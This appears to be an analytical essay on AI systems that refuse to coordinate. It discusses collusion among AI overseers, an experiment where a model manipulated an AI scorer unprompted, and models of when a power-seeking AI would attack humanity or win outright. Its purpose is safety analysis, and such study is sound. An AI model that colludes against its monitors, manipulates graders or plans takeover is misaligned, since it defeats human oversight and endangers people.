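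The risk is easier to estimate if the analyst breaks it into factors. A disaster requires that a refusing system exists, that it gains enough power to matter, and that everyone else fails to contain it. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by the probability of each condition, given the earlier ones. If the probabilities are 10%, 20% and 30%, the chance of disaster is 0.6%.

Nobody knows the figures that precisely. If each probability could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the chance of disaster could be anywhere from 0.0125% to 12.5%, a thousandfold range. An analyst can sometimes reach a decision even with a range that wide. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent one such disaster in ten. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.01%, and the whole range is above that. The analyst can recommend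 it without knowing whether advanced AI systems tend to cooperate. If the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the chance has to be above 10%, and the analyst would need much better evidence.

### Where each argument applies

The structural arguments bear on different factors, and some of them bear on only one.

| Argument | Factor | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting is wasteful, and AIs could make binding deals | Existence | Makes refusers less likely among AIs of similar strength |
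| Customers and partners drop uncooperative systems | Power | Keeps refusers weak, if others notice in time |
| Trade and punishment restrain AIs | Existence and containment | Makes refusal rarer and easier to stop while AIs still need people |
| Possible AI designs vary widely | Existence | Keeps the probability above zero |
| Some intelligent humans refuse to cooperate | Existence | Keeps the probability above zero |
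| Hidden strength and clashing commitments prevent deals | None of them | Adds another route to disaster, without any refuser |

Most of the dispute is about whether AI systems that refuse to coordinate would exist, and none of these arguments helps much in estimating how large a loss they could cause. A system's power and how well it can be contained also depend heavily on practical matters, such as which computers it can reach, how much money it controls and how quickly someone could shut it down. An analyst can investigate these without first settling what intelligent agents in general would do.

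The factors can also rise and fall together. Tools that let AIs inspect each other would probably help people inspect them too, so a world in which AIs can't trust each other may also be one in which people can't spot a dangerous AI. Suppose future AIs are equally likely to be opaque or transparent. If they are opaque, a refuser exists with probability 40% and containment fails with probability 60%. If they are transparent, the figures are 4% and 10%. Multiplying the averages, 22% and 35%, gives a joint probability of 7.7%. The correct figure is 12.2%, because the two bad conditions tend to occur together.

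### One refuser or a thousand

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, and each has a 0.1% chance of being a refuser, independently of the others. The chance that none refuses is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one refuser is about 63%. If all 1,000 are copies of one model, the chance of at least one refuser stays near 0.1%, but if one copy refuses, they all do.

The average number of refusers is one whether the systems are independent or copies, so the average doesn't distinguish the two cases. When a single independent system refuses, the 999 others might help to stop it, whereas copies would all refuse together and leave only people to stop them. Ten different models with 100 copies each fall in between. There is about a 1% chance that at least one model refuses, and if one does, all 100 of its copies probably will.

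Different models may still share a training method, and the analyst may not know whether that method produces refusers. Suppose the method is equally likely to produce no refusers or to give each system a 0.2% chance of refusing. Each system's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one refuser among 1,000 falls from 63% to 43%.

Hammond and colleagues warn that AI developers often rely on the same tools and processes, so their systems are more likely to fail in the same way. They mention a proposal for "ecosystem graphs" that would record which products depend on which models and datasets. These graphs would help an analyst estimate how many systems are independent enough that one might refuse to coordinate even if the others don't. That number may be far smaller than the number of companies selling AI.

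The chance of disaster is lower than the 63% chance that a refuser exists, because a refuser would also need enough money, computing power or access to something important to cause one, and would have to keep these resources after others noticed what it was doing. A refuser that only books restaurant tables, for example, would probably do little harm. If one refuser in 1,000 gained the necessary resources, and others failed to contain one in ten of those, the chance of disaster would be about 0.006%.

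The 1,000 copies are far less likely to exist, but the other two factors could be much higher because so many systems would refuse at once. If both were 50%, the chance of disaster would be 0.025%, about four times as high. These figures are made up, but they show why the rarer kind of refusal could be more dangerous.

### Conflict and collusion

Refusing to coordinate isn't always bad for people. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when AI systems with the same goal fail to work together. They call it conflict when systems with partly different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for them, and collusion when systems cooperate against people's wishes. An AI that refuses to deal with other AIs makes conflict more likely and collusion less likely.

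Miscoordination can look like refusal, but making AI systems more capable should help reduce it. Hammond and colleagues warn that conflict and collusion could get worse as AI becomes more capable, because the agents' own goals are then at odds with what people want. An analyst therefore can't assume that more capable models will reduce miscoordination, conflict and collusion alike.

In one experiment, language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. Those models are now old, but the same problem occurs in human fisheries. When one agent takes too much, others often take more as well, so a single agent that refuses to coordinate can do more damage than its own catch causes.

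German petrol stations are an example of the opposite problem. After many of them adopted pricing algorithms in 2017, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, and by 9% across all markets with any competition. The researchers concluded that the algorithms had learned to collude. A station whose algorithm refused to keep prices high would have helped drivers at its rivals' expense.

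### Systems that check each other

Several plans for safe AI depend on systems refusing to help each other deceive people. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, proposes dividing large tasks among many systems instead of giving them to one powerful AI. Some systems would compete to propose plans, and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan with advice from other systems, and specialised agents would carry it out under separate supervision. Drexler argues that this arrangement could give trustworthy answers even if people could not trust any single system in it.

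According to Drexler, collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that can talk freely, meet repeatedly and watch each other. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed tasks, especially if they can exchange little information and can't remember earlier decisions. The risk also depends on whether a plot can survive a defector. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face went ahead even though one agent declined to take part. But a single honest report can expose a deceptive plan that depends on every critic keeping quiet.

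Ten critics that decide independently are much more likely to expose a deception than ten copies that all decide alike, just as a human plot is more likely to be exposed when it needs many helpers. Variety among systems makes it more likely that one will act differently from the rest, which is dangerous if that system is powerful and refuses to coordinate, but helpful if it is an auditor.

A familiar objection is that 20 superintelligent systems would all do better by working together than by exposing each other, and would be clever enough to manage it. Optimists about AI deals make the same argument, but here people would be the victims. Drexler replies that clever systems may still fail to cooperate if they have few ways to communicate and know little about their situation. His case seems most convincing for large, varied groups of systems with narrow tasks. It is weaker for a debate between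 two very capable AIs, because only two parties have to collude and each may learn a lot about the other.

Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well such safety schemes resist collusion. Even an overseer that isn't colluding can be fooled. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When the model believed that another AI would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases without being told to. It never did so when it believed that a person would score them.

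Developers who want systems to check each other therefore have to test for both collusion and manipulation. Training every AI to distrust every other AI would be crude, since the same systems may later have to share a road or settle a dispute. A better solution would be to train an auditor to refuse offers from the system it audits but still cooperate with other auditors.

### Bargains with people

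An AI that refuses to deal with people removes whatever protection those deals would have given. This matters for proposals such as Salib and Goldstein's, which rely on AIs having more to gain from trade than from attack. An analyst who leaves out AIs that refuse will overestimate how much safety such a proposal provides, though the proposal may still be a good one when they are included.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of launching a successful attack without a deal, and a 2% chance with one if it keeps its agreements. A refuser would accept the money and computing power the deal provides and attack anyway, with a 60% chance of success. If 5% of AIs are refusers, the average chance of a successful attack under the deal is 4.9%, still far below 20%. The deal lowers the risk unless more than about 31% of AIs are refusers.

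According to the calculation, most of the remaining danger comes from what the deal gives to refusers. People could reduce it by handing over less at the beginning, waiting until the AI has delivered its side, or withholding anything that would be especially useful in an attack. These precautions don't require people to identify the refusers, which may be impossible if a refuser behaves well until it is ready to attack. But they make the deal less attractive to an honest AI, so people can't add them without limit.

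Having several AIs might also protect people, since some could become allies. In a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or many will shape the future, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each superintelligence has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If there were many, about a tenth would be friendly, whereas a single one probably wouldn't be. People might also join coalitions with some of the others, as small countries do. The philosophers tentatively conclude that many superintelligences would be safer than one, although people could die as bystanders if the AIs kept fighting.

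The conclusion depends on how many friendly superintelligences people need. With 20 independent superintelligences, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 88%. But if a quarter of them must be friendly to protect people, the chance is only about 4%, which is lower than the chance that a single superintelligence would be friendly. A larger population makes it more likely that some are friendly but less likely that most are.

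A friendly minority of AIs can protect people only if it can form coalitions or make the other AIs keep the peace. If the AIs refuse all deals with each other, the minority may have to fight all the others. If only the unfriendly AIs cooperate, they may defeat it. People would therefore benefit most from AIs that could cooperate with people and keep the peace with each other, but would refuse to join a plot against people.

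### An AI that needs no partners

An AI strong enough to defeat everyone else on its own is a threat whether or not it likes making deals. It might be an excellent negotiator but have concluded that it doesn't need to negotiate. Excluding AIs that refuse to coordinate from the analysis wouldn't exclude this one, and proving that equally matched AIs always cooperate wouldn't make it any safer.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of when one AI could win in this way. The first AI that wants power needs time to prepare an attack. The second AI arrives later and needs time to prepare a defence. The first wins if its attack is ready before the second's defence. If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI arrives 15 days after the first and its defence takes 3 days to prepare, the defence is ready 12 days before the attack.

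The result can change completely with the timings. With small uncertainties around those figures, the chance of a single winner in the model is about 0.3%. If an attack takes 6 days and the second AI arrives after 60, the chance is nearly 100%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a relatively high probability of a single winner is reasonable, partly because a cyberattacker needs to find only one weakness, while the defender may have to find them all. They add that large investments in security could shift the advantage to the defender.

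They also show how to set a lower limit on the probability of a single winner without knowing the exact timings. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the first AI wins however short the delay is. It also wins if the delay alone is longer than the attack. An analyst who can estimate the probability that at least one of these conditions holds can use it as the lower limit. In one of their examples, the limit is 92%, but it would be much lower if attacks were slow to prepare and defences quick.

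If an AI can't win yet, its ability to make deals with other AIs may affect when it attacks. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 2% now and will be 4% next year, but two equally strong rivals will have appeared by then. If it waits, it will have to beat them too, which cuts its chance of winning to about 1.3%. It does better to attack now, although it will almost certainly fail and alert everyone to the danger. If it could trust the rivals, the three might wait until they had a 30% chance of winning together and then divide the gains. A refusal to cooperate would help people in this case because it would lead to an early and probably unsuccessful attack.

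People shouldn't count on such warnings. Even a failed attack could kill many people. If 50 AIs each tried once with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 64%. The warnings help only if people respond to the early ones by making later attacks harder.

### Whether aligned AI would be enough

If developers could make every AI try to do what its operator wanted, which researchers call intent alignment, this would remove some causes of conflict between AIs and might seem to make other work on preventing conflict unnecessary. For example, few operators want an AI that has accidentally learned spite in training, so removing the spite would be part of aligning it. An aligned AI could also ask its operator if it wasn't sure whether they wanted a fight.

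Clifton and colleagues point out that aligned AIs could still start a conflict their operators didn't want if two conditions held. First, the AIs would have to lack some skill needed for cooperation or misunderstand what their operators wanted from negotiations. Second, consulting the operators would have to fail to prevent the conflict, which could happen if an AI had only seconds to respond or if its operator had already approved a threat without seeing where it could lead.

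An article from the Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both the American and Soviet governments regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. War could have happened without either government wanting it. Being more intelligent might have helped Kennedy and Khrushchev, but the article argues that it wouldn't have guaranteed a settlement, since they could still have disagreed about what was fair or which threats were serious.

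Hammond and colleagues claim more generally that capable, aligned AIs can together produce disastrous results even when their goals are very similar. Alignment also can't prevent a war that the operators want. An obedient AI would help fight it, and the remedy would have to come from politics or law.

A better argument for postponing the work is that aligned AI assistants could soon do it much faster than people, which is a good reason to leave some theoretical questions to them. But the assistants may arrive after developers have already built systems with incompatible ideas of fairness, or after an AI has made a commitment it can't withdraw. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that separately developed systems are especially likely to clash, because training mostly prepares an AI for partners like those it has already encountered. Developers would therefore do well to start with the problems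 that could become permanent before the assistants are ready.

Some of this work could help even if alignment fails. Developers may be unable to predict what goals a system will develop, but they can predict that selecting systems for outscoring a rival encourages spite. They can instead score each system separately. Clifton and colleagues think such broad changes are more likely to work on a misaligned AI than detailed instructions about bargaining. Developers would have to make the change early, before the AI learned to behave well just to get through training.

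Alignment would therefore make only some work on conflict unnecessary. How much remains depends on whether operators have time to intervene and whether they themselves want peace.

### The cost of remote scenarios

Someone could accept all this and still object that analysts have limited time, and that a disaster that gets attention because it is frightening may displace one that is more likely. Drexler complains that many safety researchers have wrongly assumed that, without a breakthrough in alignment, any use of advanced AI would carry catastrophic risk. He warns against basing restrictions on that assumption.

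He draws a comparison with campaigners against nuclear weapons who, according to their critics, exaggerated the dangers of radiation and reactors. The campaign didn't stop the arms race, but it added to public fears that held back safer reactors, which could have reduced carbon emissions. The comparison is a fair warning about exaggeration but a weaker argument against examining an unlikely scenario, since an analyst can examine one and report that it needs no action.

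Drexler's complaint also applies to people who take cooperation between AIs for granted. If they worry that superintelligences might collude, and so reject every plan in which AIs check each other, they may give up a useful safety measure because of a remote scenario. An analyst who demands evidence that AIs might refuse to cooperate should also demand evidence that collusion is inevitable.

Analysts can reasonably leave out AI systems that refuse to coordinate when including them couldn't change the decision. A shop that uses an AI to negotiate refunds up to $50 can treat a system that refuses like any other faulty program, as long as staff can switch it off and it has no access to anything more valuable. Commissioning a study of the system's attitude to cooperation would waste money. A government that already plans to keep every AI away from its weapons may not need a separate scenario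 for systems that refuse either, if the same barriers would stop them.

An analyst should include an AI that refuses to coordinate, even if such an AI is unlikely, when it could cause an irreversible loss or when a plan's safety depends on the AI keeping a bargain. The analyst should also ask what would happen if the bargain failed. The same applies when thousands of copies of one model will run important services. A test that found no refusals in 1,000 conversations would be weak evidence of how the copies would behave in a situation the test didn't cover.
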